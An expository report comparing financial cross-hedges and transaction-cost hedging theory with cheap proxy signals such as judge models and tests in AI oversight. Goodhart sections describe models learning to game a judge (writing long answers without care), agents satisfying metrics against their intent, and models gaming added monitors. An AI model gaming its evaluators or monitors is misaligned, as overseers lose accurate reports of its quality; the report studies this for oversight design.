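# Cheap proxy signals as imperfect hedges in AI oversight

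## What a cross-hedge shares with a cheap oversight signal

In AI oversight, a proxy signal is a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. For example, a company that wants to know whether its model gives sound medical advice can pay physicians to read the answers, but physicians are slow and expensive. So the company has a second model score the answers, and perhaps asks physicians about a few of them. The second model's score is a proxy for the physicians' careful judgement, which is the true target.

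Traders face a similar problem. Someone who stands to lose money when the price of one asset moves can offset the risk by trading that same asset, or a cheaper one whose price moves in roughly the same way. Finance calls trading the cheaper one a cross-hedge, and has worked out what it saves and what risk it leaves. The comparison with AI oversight is this report's own analogy, not an established result in either field. One piece of algebra carries over exactly, some of the rest carries over loosely, and some does not carry over at all.

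### Options, delta hedging and the cost of a trade

The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, defines a call option as a contract that gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price on or before a fixed date. Suppose a bank sells a call on 100 shares at $50 each. If the shares are worth $60 when the option expires, the buyer can still buy them for $50, and the bank loses $1,000 minus the fee it charged for the option. The bank wants to earn that fee without betting on the share price.

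A bank that has sold a call option on 100 shares can offset most of its risk by holding some of the shares, which is called delta hedging. An option's delta is the expected change in its price when the price of the underlying asset moves by one unit. With a delta of 0.5, the option gains $0.50 per share when the share price rises by $1, so the bank buys 50 shares. If the share price rises by $1, the bank owes $50 more on the option and earns $50 on the shares.

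But delta changes with the share price and the time left, so the bank has to keep buying and selling to stay covered. The Black–Scholes model, the standard theory of option prices, assumes that the bank can do this continuously and for free, in which case the hedge removes all the risk. The costs of real trades include brokerage fees and slippage, the extent to which a purchase pushes the price up and a sale pushes it down (Nanyonga and Davison, 2025, *Hedging Options on Asset Portfolios against Just One Underlying Asset*). Traders often gauge slippage by the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. If the cost is a fixed percentage of the value traded, however small, continuous rebalancing in the Black–Scholes model would cost an infinite amount.

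Trading once a day has a finite cost, but it can still be expensive. In one of Nanyonga and Davison's simulations, the hedger rebalanced 252 times in a year. With free trading, the hedged position was worth 4.46 on average with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with a standard deviation of 6.86 for the unhedged option. A cost of 0.5% per trade cut the average by more than a quarter, to 3.23. In a matching simulation with a cost of 0.1%, the average fell only from 4.47 to 4.23. A hedger can trade less often and accept larger errors between trades, build the cost into the hedge as Hayne Leland proposed in 1985, or look for something cheaper to trade.

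### Hedging with the wrong asset

An airline worried about rising jet fuel prices can buy heating oil futures, contracts that set a price now for heating oil to be delivered later. CPA Québec's dictionary entry *Cross-hedge* gives this example. Jet fuel and heating oil prices tend to rise together, so gains on the futures offset much, but not all, of the extra cost of jet fuel. The basis is the gap between the price of the asset itself and the price of the futures contract, and basis risk is the risk that this gap changes unexpectedly while the hedge is in place. Hedgers mostly accept this risk deliberately because the imperfect hedge is cheaper or easier to trade, according to the Risk.net glossary entry *Basis risk*.

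Note that a wide gap does no harm if it stays put. Only its movements hurt.

How much risk remains? Take a single period. Let s be the change in the price of the exposed asset, f the change in the price of the hedging asset, and h the hedge ratio, the amount of the hedging asset that the hedger sells for each unit of exposure. The hedger's position changes by s − hf, and its variance is

Var(s − hf) = Var(s) − 2h·Cov(s, f) + h²·Var(f).

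This is a parabola in h that opens upwards. Its slope is −2·Cov(s, f) + 2h·Var(f), which is zero at

h* = Cov(s, f) / Var(f).

A lecture note from the University of Leicester's *Optimal Hedge Ratio* gives the same answer in another form: the correlation ρ times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Put h* back into the variance and what remains is Var(s) − Cov(s, f)²/Var(f). Since ρ² is Cov(s, f)² divided by the product of the two variances, that equals

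Var(s)·(1 − ρ²).

So the best hedge removes a share ρ² of the variance and leaves 1 − ρ². *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Futures Hedging* (Lien, Lee and colleagues, 2012) traces the reasoning to Johnson in 1960, Stein in 1961 and above all Ederington in 1979. Most earlier theory had assumed a "naive" hedge, with one unit of the hedging asset for each unit of exposure. If the two assets are equally volatile, the naive hedge leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the original variance, so it removes none of the variance at a correlation of 0.5 and increases risk below that.

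Because variance is measured in squared units, it makes the hedge look better than it is. People feel risk in dollars or in points on a scale, so standard deviation is the better guide, and the hedge reduces it by a smaller percentage.

| Correlation ρ | Variance removed, ρ² | Variance left, 1 − ρ² | Standard deviation left, √(1 − ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 36% | 60% |
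| 0.9 | 81% | 19% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2% | 14% |

A correlation of 0.8 leaves 60% of the typical error. Halving the error takes a correlation of about 0.87, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 0.995. Nanyonga and Davison show the same relationship when they write one asset's random shocks as 0.99 times the other's plus 0.141 times an independent shock. In their simulations, 0.99 was the only correlation at which the cheaper asset ever came out best.

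Actual cross-hedges can do far worse than that. In the late 1970s, American banks wanted to hedge their certificates of deposit, a form of bank borrowing, but had no futures contract on them, so some used Treasury bill futures. *The Hedging Performance of the New Futures Markets* (Hicks, 1980) used Tuesday prices from January 1976 to September 1979 to calculate that this could have removed between 24% and 69% of the variance, depending on how long the hedge lasted and how far off the contract's delivery month was. In the table's terms, between 56% and 87% of the standard deviation would have remained.

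More troubling, the results differed greatly between years. Four-week hedges begun ten months before the delivery month removed 0.2% of the variance in 1977 and 75% in 1979, and the best hedge ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.54. A banker who applied one year's ratio in the other would have held far too large or too small a hedge. More generally, Lien and colleagues state that a ratio estimated on past data is guaranteed to be right for later data only if the relation between the two prices has not changed.

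### The same trade in AI oversight

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two reasons why the true target is hard to measure in AI. Having people evaluate a system's behaviour frequently is expensive, and some tasks, such as summarising a whole book or writing complex code, produce behaviour that is hard for people to judge at all. Overseers therefore use cheaper signals. One is the automated rating, a score that one model gives to another model's output. A programmer can also run tests on a model's code instead of reading it, and a company with many users can count clicks or thumbs up as a sign that the answers were good.

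None of these is a price, but the algebra above applies directly because it holds for any two correlated quantities. Let s be an expert's score for an output, measured from the average, and f the automated rating of the same output. Then h* is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of s from f, and 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in s that the prediction does not explain. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the rating correlates with them at 0.8, the typical error on a single output is 6 points.

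The rest of the mapping is looser.

| In a cross-hedge | In AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Exposure: the price of the asset behind the option | The true quality of the model's outputs |
| The right asset to trade | Expert judgement of those outputs |
| The cheaper, related asset | A proxy signal: an automated rating, a test suite, user clicks |
| Trading cost: fees and slippage | The cost of each expert review |
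| Hedge ratio | The weight that the overseer gives to the proxy |
| Basis risk | The risk that proxy and expert part ways |
| Rebalancing as prices move | Fresh expert checks, and new weights, as the model or its users change |

A judge model that scores every answer ten points too high has a wide basis but no basis risk, because the overseer can subtract ten. Real judges' errors are less uniform. *TraderBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, had three leading models grade the same answers. On the knowledge-retrieval questions, Gemini-3-Flash gave 78.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 49.4, but on options trading they were only about 3 points apart, so no single correction would reconcile them. In the cryptocurrency section, where the benchmark measured trading performance directly instead of using a judge, the scores stayed within 0.3 points of each other. The gaps between judges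 show how much the proxies disagree, not how far each is from an expert's score, but when two judges differ by nearly 29 points, at least one must be far from that score.

The analogy is weakest on cost. A hedger pays to trade the right asset but can usually watch its price for free. Hicks had nearly four years of quotations to work with. In oversight, every pair of scores used to estimate ρ includes an expert judgement that someone had to pay for. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), for example, used 1,600 text summaries that people had already rated. It scored them with two proxies, a reward model (a network that gives each text a single number for quality) and a general-purpose language model that graded against a written rubric. For each quality studied, it used 480 summaries to calibrate the proxies and 1,120 to check the result.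 An overseer who starts without such a collection also starts without knowing the correlation, and may be running a hedge of unknown quality.

### Replacing, combining, maximising

An overseer can put a proxy to three different uses, and the same correlation means something different in each.

A proxy can *replace* the true measurement, so that the overseer decides from the automated rating alone, without asking the expert. This is the plain cross-hedge, with the wrong asset held in place of the right one. The overseer bears all the residual error, plus any unmeasured constant offset.

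A proxy signal can be combined with the true measurement. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, proposed evaluating the real objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy frequently when the real objective is too expensive to evaluate often. A moderately correlated proxy can then still be useful, because the true measurements show where it goes wrong. The closest equivalent in finance would be a hedger who trades the cheap substitute daily and the matching asset occasionally.

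A model can also be trained to *maximise* the proxy. Training then repeatedly adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher, a process with no counterpart in hedging.

In practice, the uses overlap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates its proposal with an agent that learns Atari games from a handful of true reward signals and otherwise relies on the score displayed on the screen, so it is combining and maximising at once. A rating that a company adopts only to monitor its model moves towards the third use as soon as the developers compare several versions of the model and choose the highest-rated one.

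### A price does not try to please the hedger

An airline that buys heating oil may slightly move its price, a cost known as slippage, but the purchase doesn't change why heating oil and jet fuel prices move together. There are exceptions, such as a trader who buys enough of a commodity to control its price, but an ordinary hedger can treat the correlation ρ as a fact about the market. A model in training, by contrast, reacts to the signal that scores it, because training changes the model to raise that signal.

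*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a general form of this worry from the economist Charles Goodhart, that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control what happens. The collapse is not immediate, and a mild version of the effect is harmless. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* points out that optimising a proxy implicitly selects for cases where the proxy exceeds the true value. Suppose proxy and target are jointly normal with ρ = 0.8, and an overseer picks the best-rated of 1,000 outputs. Its rating will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and its true quality only about 2.6. The output is somewhat worse than its rating suggests but still very good, and the overseer could have predicted the shortfall from ρ.

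*Photons = Tokens* (2026), an essay on the economics of AI, extends this picture to optimisation in general. It calls 1 − ρ² the gaming fraction and argues that more optimisation pressure amplifies real improvement and gaming in a fixed proportion, which depends on the proxy and not on the optimiser. Of the AI sources here, it comes closest to the hedger's formula, and it shares the hedger's assumption that ρ stays constant. If ρ did stay constant and were positive, optimising the proxy harder would always improve the target somewhat further.

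*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) sets out to measure a version of Goodhart's law in which optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point makes performance on the true objective worse. A fixed positive correlation cannot produce such a turning point, so the relation between proxy and objective must change during optimisation. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes two ways this can happen. Extreme values of the proxy may occur in conditions quite unlike those in which the relation was observed. Intervening can also break the link between proxy and goal when that link is indirect. For example, suppose careful answers tend to be long, and a judge model has learned to score long answers higher. Length is a fair sign of care until someone trains a model on the judge's scores, because that model can then learn to write long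 answers without taking care.

A trader can add a second asset to a poor hedge, and an overseer can likewise add a second judge or a monitor that looks for gaming. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which describes agents that satisfied a metric while violating its intent, warns that the models under oversight may game these defences too. An airline that hedges with heating oil does not face this risk.

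## Theory of hedging with costly trades and an imperfect hedge

The formula 1 − ρ² describes a hedge that is set up once and never adjusted. A bank that hedges an option has to keep trading, and when and how much it should trade depends on what each trade costs. The theory first dealt with costly trades in the option's underlying asset, and later with costly trades in an asset imperfectly correlated with it.

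### Why continuous trading costs an infinite amount

In the Black–Scholes model, the typical price move over a period grows with the square root of the period's length, because ups and downs partly cancel. If a share has a volatility of 20% a year, its returns have a standard deviation of about 10% over three months and 1.26% over a trading day.

Suppose a hedger who trades once a day switches to four times a day. Each interval is a quarter as long, so the typical price move within it is half as large, and so is the adjustment to the hedge. But there are four times as many adjustments, so the hedger trades twice as many shares over the year and, if the cost is a fixed percentage of the value traded, pays twice as much. Trading sixteen times a day costs four times as much as trading once a day, and the cost keeps rising without limit as trading becomes more frequent.

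If δt is the interval between trades and k is the cost rate, the number of trades grows like 1/δt while their size shrinks like √δt, so the total cost grows like k/√δt. *Option Replication with Transaction Costs* (Ahn, Dayal and colleagues, 1998) uses this scaling to explain why frequent trading has a useful limit only if costs shrink too. A lower fixed cost rate only delays the problem, since a hedger whose rate is a hundredth as large pays the same total when trading 10,000 times as often.

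### Leland's adjusted volatility

In 1985 Leland proposed that the hedger trade at fixed intervals and add the expected trading costs to the price of the option. This requires only a small change to the Black–Scholes formula, because trading costs and the ordinary losses of hedging both depend on the option's gamma (Γ), the rate at which its delta changes with the share price.

Suppose a bank has sold a call and holds delta shares as a hedge. Over one interval of length δt, the share price S moves by a fraction R. The hedge offsets most of the change in the option's value, but that value curves upwards in S, with curvature Γ, so the bank loses about ½ΓS²R² whether the price rises or falls. On average R² is σ²δt, where σ is the volatility, so the expected loss is ½ΓS²σ²δt. The ordinary Black–Scholes price already includes compensation for this loss.

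The bank then adjusts its holding by trading shares worth about ΓS²|R|. Let k be the round-trip cost, for buying a share and later selling it, so that a single trade costs k/2 of its value. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π)·σ√δt, so the expected trading cost is ½ΓS²·k·√(2/π)·σ√δt. Add the two amounts and the result is

½ΓS²σ²δt·(1 + A), where A = √(2/π)·k / (σ√δt).

Trading costs thus have the same effect as a higher variance. The bank replaces σ² with σ²(1 + A) in the Black–Scholes formula, so it charges a higher price and holds a slightly different delta. A, the Leland number, is roughly 0.8 (√(2/π)) times the round-trip cost divided by the typical price move between two trades.

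For example, suppose a share costs $100 and a one-year call on it has a strike price (the price at which the buyer may buy the share) of $100. The volatility is 20%, the round-trip cost is 1% and the interest rate is zero. Without trading costs, the option would be worth $7.97.

| Trades per year | Typical move between trades | Leland number A | Adjusted volatility | Option price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
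| 12 | 5.8% | 0.14 | 21.3% | $8.50 |
| 252 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 25.6% | $10.17 |
| 2,520 | 0.4% | 2.00 | 34.7% | $13.76 |

Monthly trading adds 53 cents to the option's price and daily trading adds $2.20. At ten trades a day, the bank has to charge $5.79 for its trading costs, nearly three quarters of the option's value before those costs. As the interval between trades shrinks towards zero, the adjusted volatility grows without limit and the option's price approaches $100, the price of the share. Zhao and Ziemba (2003) point out in *On Leland's Option Hedging Strategy with Transaction Costs* that the bank is then hedging by holding one share throughout.

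In this example, A passes 1 at about 628 trades a year. Above that point, the formula still gives a price for a bank that has sold a call, though a high one, but it fails for a hedger who owns the option. This hedger gains ½ΓS²R² from each move and pays the trading costs out of that gain, so the adjusted variance is σ²(1 − A). When A exceeds 1, this is negative, which is impossible for a variance and means that the trades cost more on average than the moves bring in.

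Avellaneda and Paras (1994), in *Dynamic Hedging Portfolios for Derivative Securities*, allow for portfolios whose value curves upward at some asset prices and downward at others. They conclude that a hedger can use adjusted delta hedging only if A is below 1. When A is 1 or more, they propose strategies that trade at every interval during some periods and not at all during others. Finding those periods requires solving an obstacle problem, an equation whose solution must stay on one side of a barrier.

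### An error that does not vanish

Leland also claimed that the hedging error, with trading costs included, approaches zero as trading becomes more frequent. Kabanov and Safarian (1997), in *On Leland's strategy of option pricing with transactions costs*, proved that this is false when the cost rate is constant. In the limit, the hedge falls short of what the bank owes. The claim holds if the cost rate falls towards zero as the number of trades grows, but a bank can't expect its broker to lower the rate in this way.

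*Approximate hedging problem with transaction costs in stochastic volatility markets* (Nguyen and Pergamenshchikov, 2015) reviews the problem and traces the gap to the estimate of how much the bank trades. Leland counted the trades caused by price moves, but an option's delta also drifts as time passes, even if the share price doesn't change. Over a short interval, this drift is normally negligible compared with the random part of the change in delta. But with very frequent trading, the adjusted volatility becomes so large that the drift stays in proportion to the random part, however short the interval. Adding a fixed shift to a symmetric random quantity always raises its average size, so the bank trades more than it has charged for. A later strategy by Lépinette corrects the holding for the accumulated drift and removes the discrepancy.

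*Leland's approach to option pricing* (Grandits and Schachinger, 1999) shows that for final share prices very close to the strike, the limiting shortfall is about half the strike price times the percentage cost of a single trade. In the example above that is $100 × 0.5% ÷ 2, or 25 cents. At the trading frequencies where this limit applies, the bank is charging almost $100 for the option, which is a bigger problem than the shortfall. At more ordinary frequencies, the hedge can produce a surplus instead. Grandits and Schachinger simulated 128 trades with a volatility of 20% and a cost of 1% per trade, 5,000 times for each of 51 final share prices. For final prices near the strike, the hedge on average ended with more than the bank needed.

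Zhao and Ziemba's simulations seem to show a much worse failure. With a volatility of 25% and a cost rate of 0.1%, the average shortfall on a $100 share rose from between 18 and 30 cents at 260 trades a year to between 75 cents and $1.46 at 8,320. I would not put much weight on

 these figures, because the paper's bookkeeping charges k on every single trade, while its volatility formula is Leland's, in which k covers a round trip. The simulated bank therefore collects about half of the costs it pays. For an option with a strike of $100, the missing half comes to roughly 24 cents at 260 trades and $1.29 at 8,320, about the size of the reported shortfalls. In *Comments on and corrigendum to "Hedging errors with Leland's option model"* (2007), Zhao and Ziemba corrected a later paper on the same strategy.

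### Holding still inside a band

Trading on a fixed timetable is wasteful because the hedger pays for trades when delta has barely changed, and waits for the next scheduled trade even when it has changed a lot. In 1989 Hodges and Neuberger looked for the best timing instead. In *The best hedging strategy*, Whalley and Wilmott explain Hodges and Neuberger's answer plainly and give simple formulas for small trading costs.

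The hedger in this approach has a stated risk aversion, γ, and a risk with variance V is roughly as bad as a sure loss of γV/2. The best strategy is to keep the number of shares within a band around the Black–Scholes delta and trade only when it reaches the edge. If costs are proportional to the value traded, the hedger then trades just enough to stay inside the band. If every trade costs the same fixed fee, the hedger trades all the way back to the centre, since a large trade costs no more than a small one. With both kinds of cost, the best stopping point is between the edge and the centre.

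The width of the band grows with the cube root of a proportional cost and with the fourth root of a fixed one. A rough argument gives both exponents. Let w be the distance from the centre of the band to its edge. The variance from being off-centre grows like w². A random walk takes time proportional to w² to move a distance w, so a hedger who pays a fixed fee b per trade pays about b/w² per unit of time. The sum b/w² + w² is smallest when w⁴ is proportional to b. With a proportional cost k, the hedger trades an amount of order w in each period of length w², which costs about k/w per unit of time. The sum k/w + w² is smallest when w³ is proportional to k.

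With the constants put back and an interest rate of zero, Whalley and Wilmott's formulas are

- proportional cost: w = (3aSΓ² / 2γ)^(1/3), where a is the cost rate for a single trade;
- fixed cost: w = (12bΓ² / γ)^(1/4), where b is the fee.

In the earlier example, a is 0.5%, and the option's delta is 0.54 and its gamma about 0.02. If the hedger's risk aversion γ is 1 per dollar, so that a risk with a standard deviation of $1 is as bad as a certain loss of 50 cents, then w is 0.067. The hedger keeps between 0.47 and 0.61 shares for each option and first trades after the price has moved by about $3.40, nearly three times a typical daily move.

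Because of the roots, even tiny costs justify a good deal of waiting. If the proportional cost falls to a thousandth of its former level, the band is still a tenth as wide as before. Whalley and Wilmott also report a 1994 comparison by Mohamed of three strategies: trading at fixed intervals, trading after fixed changes in delta, and trading at the edge of a band whose width varies with gamma as in the formula. The third did best, with costs about 20% below the runner-up's. However, Mohamed used a different standard of success, which was that the hedger should make a profit in 95% of simulations.

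An overseer could copy this rule by calling in experts when a proxy's error reaches a threshold, but would usually have to pay an expert just to learn how large the error is.

### A costly hedge in an imperfectly correlated asset

So far the hedger has traded the underlying asset. *Optimal partial hedging of options with small transaction costs* (Whalley, 2006) combines trading costs with an imperfect hedge. An investor owns options on an asset S but does not trade S. S may be a basket of many thinly traded shares, or the investor may be an executive whose employer forbids trading in the company's shares. The investor can trade another asset, M, for a fixed cost per trade plus a cost proportional to the value traded.

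Both prices follow the usual random walk, with volatility η for S and σ for M, and their returns have correlation ρ. The value H of the options is their certainty equivalent: the sure amount of money that the investor would accept in place of the options and the best available hedge. When trading costs are small, H is close to the solution of

∂H/∂t + rS·∂H/∂S − rH + ½η²S²·∂²H/∂S² − ½γ̂η²(1 − ρ²)S²(∂H/∂S)² = 0,

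where r is the interest rate and γ̂ is the investor's risk aversion, adjusted for interest.

Without its last term, this is the Black–Scholes equation. In that term, the factor η²S²(∂H/∂S)² is the variance of the options' value per unit of time. Multiplying by 1 − ρ² leaves the part that no holding of M can remove, and multiplying by γ̂/2 converts it into money. So the residual variance of the one-period hedge becomes a charge that accrues for as long as the investor holds the options. The cost of trading does not appear in the equation and enters only through smaller corrections to H.

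The best strategy is again a no-trade band, but now for the dollar value held in M. Its centre, apart from whatever the investor would hold in M anyway, is

−ρ·(η/σ)·S·∂H/∂S.

This is the one-period hedge ratio applied to the options' dollar exposure. The minus sign means that the owner of a call sells M. Whalley uses volatilities of 30% for S and 25% for M. With those volatilities and a call with a delta of 0.6 on a $100 asset, the investor sells $64.80 of M for each option at a correlation of 0.9, $57.60 at 0.8 and $43.20 at 0.6. These figures hold delta fixed, but delta also falls as the correlation falls, so the amount sold actually declines a little faster.

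The width of the band still scales with the cube root of a proportional cost and the fourth root of a fixed one, but it now depends on delta as well as gamma. When M moves on its own, the dollar value of the holding moves away from the investor's target, and a larger holding moves further. Near the strike price, the band narrows as the correlation ρ falls. When the underlying price is well above the strike, the band in Whalley's examples first widens as ρ drops from 1, because M moves more on its own, and then narrows as the holding becomes small. Changes in ρ move the centre of the band much more than they change its width.

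The investor therefore trades less when the asset is less correlated, so total trading costs fall. But for the parameter values that Whalley considers, the options still lose value as correlation falls, because the added unhedgeable risk outweighs the saving. The risk outweighs the saving because the 1 − ρ² term is in the main equation and does not shrink as trading costs fall, while the saving can't exceed the trading costs, which the model assumes are small.

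In a rough example, lowering the correlation adds more in risk charges than it saves in trading costs, but not by a huge margin. Whalley's base case has a risk aversion of one millionth per dollar and options with a combined strike price of $1 million, equivalent to 10,000 calls with a strike price of $100. If delta stays at 0.6 for a year and interest is ignored, each call's value has a standard deviation of $18. The charge for the remaining risk rises from about 31 cents per call at a correlation of 0.9 to 58 cents at 0.8, an increase of 27 cents. With a trading cost of 1%, the smaller hedge saves about 7 cents when the investor opens it, a similar amount at the end, and a few cents in between.

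All the calls depend on the same asset, so their risks add up instead of averaging out, and the charge per call grows in proportion to the number of calls. With 100,000 calls, the drop in correlation from 0.9 to 0.8 costs about $2.75 per call, while the proportional trading costs per call do not grow. Whalley therefore concludes that high correlation generally matters more than low cost in choosing a hedging asset, especially for large positions and long maturities. An overseer who relies on one judge model for millions of outputs faces a similar problem if the judge makes the same mistake on all of them. If the judge's mistakes are independent, they largely cancel in the average, and the comparison with a large option position does not hold.

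Whalley holds the trading cost rate fixed as the correlation changes, so the saving comes from trading less of M, not from M being cheaper to trade than S. Someone choosing between an expensive exact hedge and a cheap imperfect one has to compare the full difference in trading costs with the charge for the remaining risk. The model gives the terms of that comparison, but which hedge is better depends on their values.

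### If the correlation is wrong

In these models, a hedger can lower trading costs by accepting a somewhat larger hedging error, and can reduce that error again if trading becomes cheaper. Trading more often does not remove the risk left by an imperfect correlation. But Whalley's investor knows the correlation, ρ, in advance, and it never changes. The Treasury bill hedges of the 1970s show that this is a strong assumption.

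The one-period formula shows roughly how much harm a wrong correlation estimate can do. Suppose two assets are equally volatile and the hedger, believing their correlation is 0.8, sells 0.8 units of one for each unit held of the other. The hedger expects 36% of the variance to remain. If the true correlation is 0.6, the remaining variance is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8², or 68%. The best possible hedge would have left 64%, so the wrong ratio itself does little harm. The larger problem is that the hedger carries nearly twice the expected variance, and may have taken a larger position because of the low estimate. If the true correlation is below 0.4, the hedge leaves more variance than no hedge at all.

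## Simulations in which the cheaper asset beats the right one

Whalley's model shows how much a hedger loses as the correlation falls. Nanyonga and Davison used simulations to compare a cheap, imperfect hedge directly with an expensive, exact one, a comparison missing from Whalley's model. They conjectured that when trading costs money, there is a correlation above which the hedger should trade a cheaper, related asset (the "wrong" asset) instead of the option's own underlying asset (the "right" asset).

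### The set-up

An investor owns a one-year call option with a strike price of 50 on a share that currently costs 50. The investor hedges by selling shares short, so if the share price falls, the short sale gains money and the option loses value. The related asset also starts at 50. Both assets have a volatility of 20% and an expected return of 5% a year, and the interest rate is 2%.

The investor can hedge with the right asset, hedge with the wrong asset, or not hedge at all. Nanyonga and Davison compared these choices at eight correlations (0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.99) and with 2, 4, 12, 52 or 252 trades a year, using 10,000 simulated price paths each time. They ranked the choices by

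score = average value − λ × standard deviation.

The paper calls λ the market price of risk, but it works as a measure of the investor's risk aversion, with values of 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the preliminary simulation with free trading, the right asset has an average of 4.46 and a standard deviation of 1.00, which give it a score of 3.96 at λ = 0.5, compared with 0.97 for no hedge.

### Which choice won

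The table gives the best choice for each pair of trading costs. Each cost is a percentage of the value of every trade.

| Cost: wrong / right asset | Wrong asset best | Right asset best | No hedge best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0.1% | ρ = 0.99 only: at λ = 0.2 always, at λ = 0.3 and 0.5 with 252 trades | All other cases | Never |
| 0% / 1% | ρ = 0.99, always | ρ ≤ 0.8: at λ = 2 always, at λ = 0.5 with up to 52 trades, at λ = 0.3 with up to 12 | ρ ≤ 0.8: all other cases |
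| 1% / 2% | ρ = 0.99, always | ρ ≤ 0.8: at λ = 2 always, at λ = 0.5 with up to 12 trades | ρ ≤ 0.8: all other cases |
| 10% / 10% | Never | λ = 2 with up to 12 trades | All other cases |
| 10% / 20% | Never | Never | Always |

The wrong asset came first only at a correlation of 0.99, and even there a saving of 0.1% per trade was too small to make it the better choice for an investor who strongly disliked risk. The simulations include no correlations between 0.8 and 0.99, so they show only that any threshold lies somewhere in that range. The range is wide, since the standard deviation left by the best hedge falls from 60% to 14% across it.

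Research on such hedges often concentrates on high correlations. For example, *Performance of utility-based strategies for hedging basis risk* (Monoyios, 2003) studies a traded asset whose correlation with the untraded one is typically close to 1. Even in this range, a correlation of 0.95 leaves 31% of the standard deviation unhedged, more than twice as much as a correlation of 0.99.

The wrong asset sometimes beat the right one but was still worse than not hedging at all. This happened when the wrong asset was free, the right one cost 1%, the correlation was 0.8, λ was 0.3, and the investor traded 52 or 252 times a year.

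Not hedging also benefited from the choice of parameters. The shares earn 5% a year on average and cash earns 2%, so an investor who sells shares short gives up some expected return. With these parameters, the unhedged option is worth about 5.4 on average, compared with about 4.5 for a hedged one before trading costs. At λ = 0.2, that difference offsets an increase of more than 4 in the standard deviation. An overseer who leaves a model's outputs unchecked saves the cost of checking but gets no similar bonus.

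### Problems with the rankings

Nanyonga and Davison publish these comparisons as ticks and crosses, without the scores, so a narrow win looks the same as a large one. Some of the wins may be due to chance. With 10,000 paths and a standard deviation of 6.86, the average has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than some of the differences in trading costs.

The paper's summary table also disagrees with its detailed results. For costs of 0% and 1%, the summary lists no cases where not hedging is best, but in the detailed table it is best at every trading frequency when λ is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.8 or lower. For costs of 10% on both assets and λ of 0.5, the summary lists both hedging with the right asset and not hedging as best for the same cases. The table above follows the detailed results and the paper's text.

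In the 1% / 2% row, the paper ranks the wrong asset with a correlation of 0.99 first at λ = 0.2, which is hard to believe. At the same λ, not hedging beat hedging with the right asset when the right asset cost 1% to trade. The wrong asset also costs 1% here and is a slightly worse hedge, so it should lose to not hedging too. With 252 trades, the paper's other figures imply a score of roughly 1.7 for this hedge and 3.9 for not hedging. The wrong asset's wins at 0.99 are therefore more convincing when it is free to trade.

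The paper also prints the Leland number incorrectly. The printed square root covers the whole expression:

A = √( (2/π) · k / (σ√δt) ).

In the standard form, used by Avellaneda and Paras, the square root covers only 2/π, and k is the cost of a round trip. Nanyonga and Davison charge k on every trade, so a round trip costs 2k. Other papers convert between per-trade and round-trip costs explicitly. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) enters its proportional cost into Leland's formula as 2κ, and *Analysis of the nonlinear option pricing model under variable transaction costs* (2016) starts from a round-trip cost and charges half of it on each trade.

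At a cost of 1% and 252 trades a year, the printed formula gives a Leland number of 0.71, which is below the limit of 1 for ordinary cost-adjusted hedging. The standard formula, with a round-trip cost of 2%, gives 1.27, which is above it. The mistake does not affect the rankings, because the simulated investor trades using the plain Black–Scholes delta, which does not depend on the Leland number.

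The paper concludes that not hedging is always better when the Leland number, A, is above 1, but its own results contradict this. It reports that every Leland number is above 1 when both assets cost 10% to trade, yet the right asset is still the best choice in that case at λ = 2 with 2, 4 or 12 trades. The Leland number compares costs with price moves but doesn't account for how much the investor minds risk, so it is not enough to decide whether to hedge.

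### A hedge that is too large

When the simulated investor trades the wrong asset, the size of the hedge does not depend on the correlation, ρ. The investor uses the wrong asset's own price to compute the delta of a call on that asset, then sells that many shares, so the hedge is as large at a correlation of 0.2 as at 0.99. In Whalley's model, by contrast, the best holding is proportional to ρ.

This amounts to offsetting an option on one share with a copy of an option on another, a "naive" one-for-one hedge. It leaves 2(1 − ρ) of the variance, where ρ is now the correlation between the two options' values, so it reduces risk only if ρ is above 0.5.

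The formula roughly matches the paper's first simulation, which has free trading and a correlation of 0.2. The unhedged option has a standard deviation of 6.86, and hedging it with the wrong asset raises this to 8.86. That makes the variance (8.86/6.86)² = 1.67 times as large, while the formula predicts 1.6. A second simulation, with the two assets swapped, gives 1.63. An exact match is unlikely because of chance and because the values of two options don't have quite the same correlation as the two share prices. So the wrong asset increased risk mainly because the investor held too much of it. With the best hedge ratio, it would have reduced the standard deviation by 2%.

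| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation left, best ratio | Standard deviation left, unscaled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 126% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 14% |

The unscaled ratio hardly matters at high correlations, so it does not explain why the wrong asset did worse than the right one at 0.8, but it matters a great deal when the wrong asset is compared with no hedge. At λ = 2, with a free wrong asset, Nanyonga and Davison found that not hedging was better than hedging with the wrong asset at correlations up to 0.55 and worse from 0.7 upwards. That is about what the formula predicts for a hedge of fixed size. A free hedge of the right size would reduce risk at least a little at any correlation above zero.

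The same mistake is easy to make with an automated rating. Suppose a judge model's scores have the same average and spread as the experts' scores, but correlate with them at only 0.4. An overseer who takes each rating at face value will have a larger mean squared error than one who gives every output the average score. The overseer should instead move each estimate only 40% of the way from the average towards the rating, which makes the typical error about 8% smaller than using the average alone.

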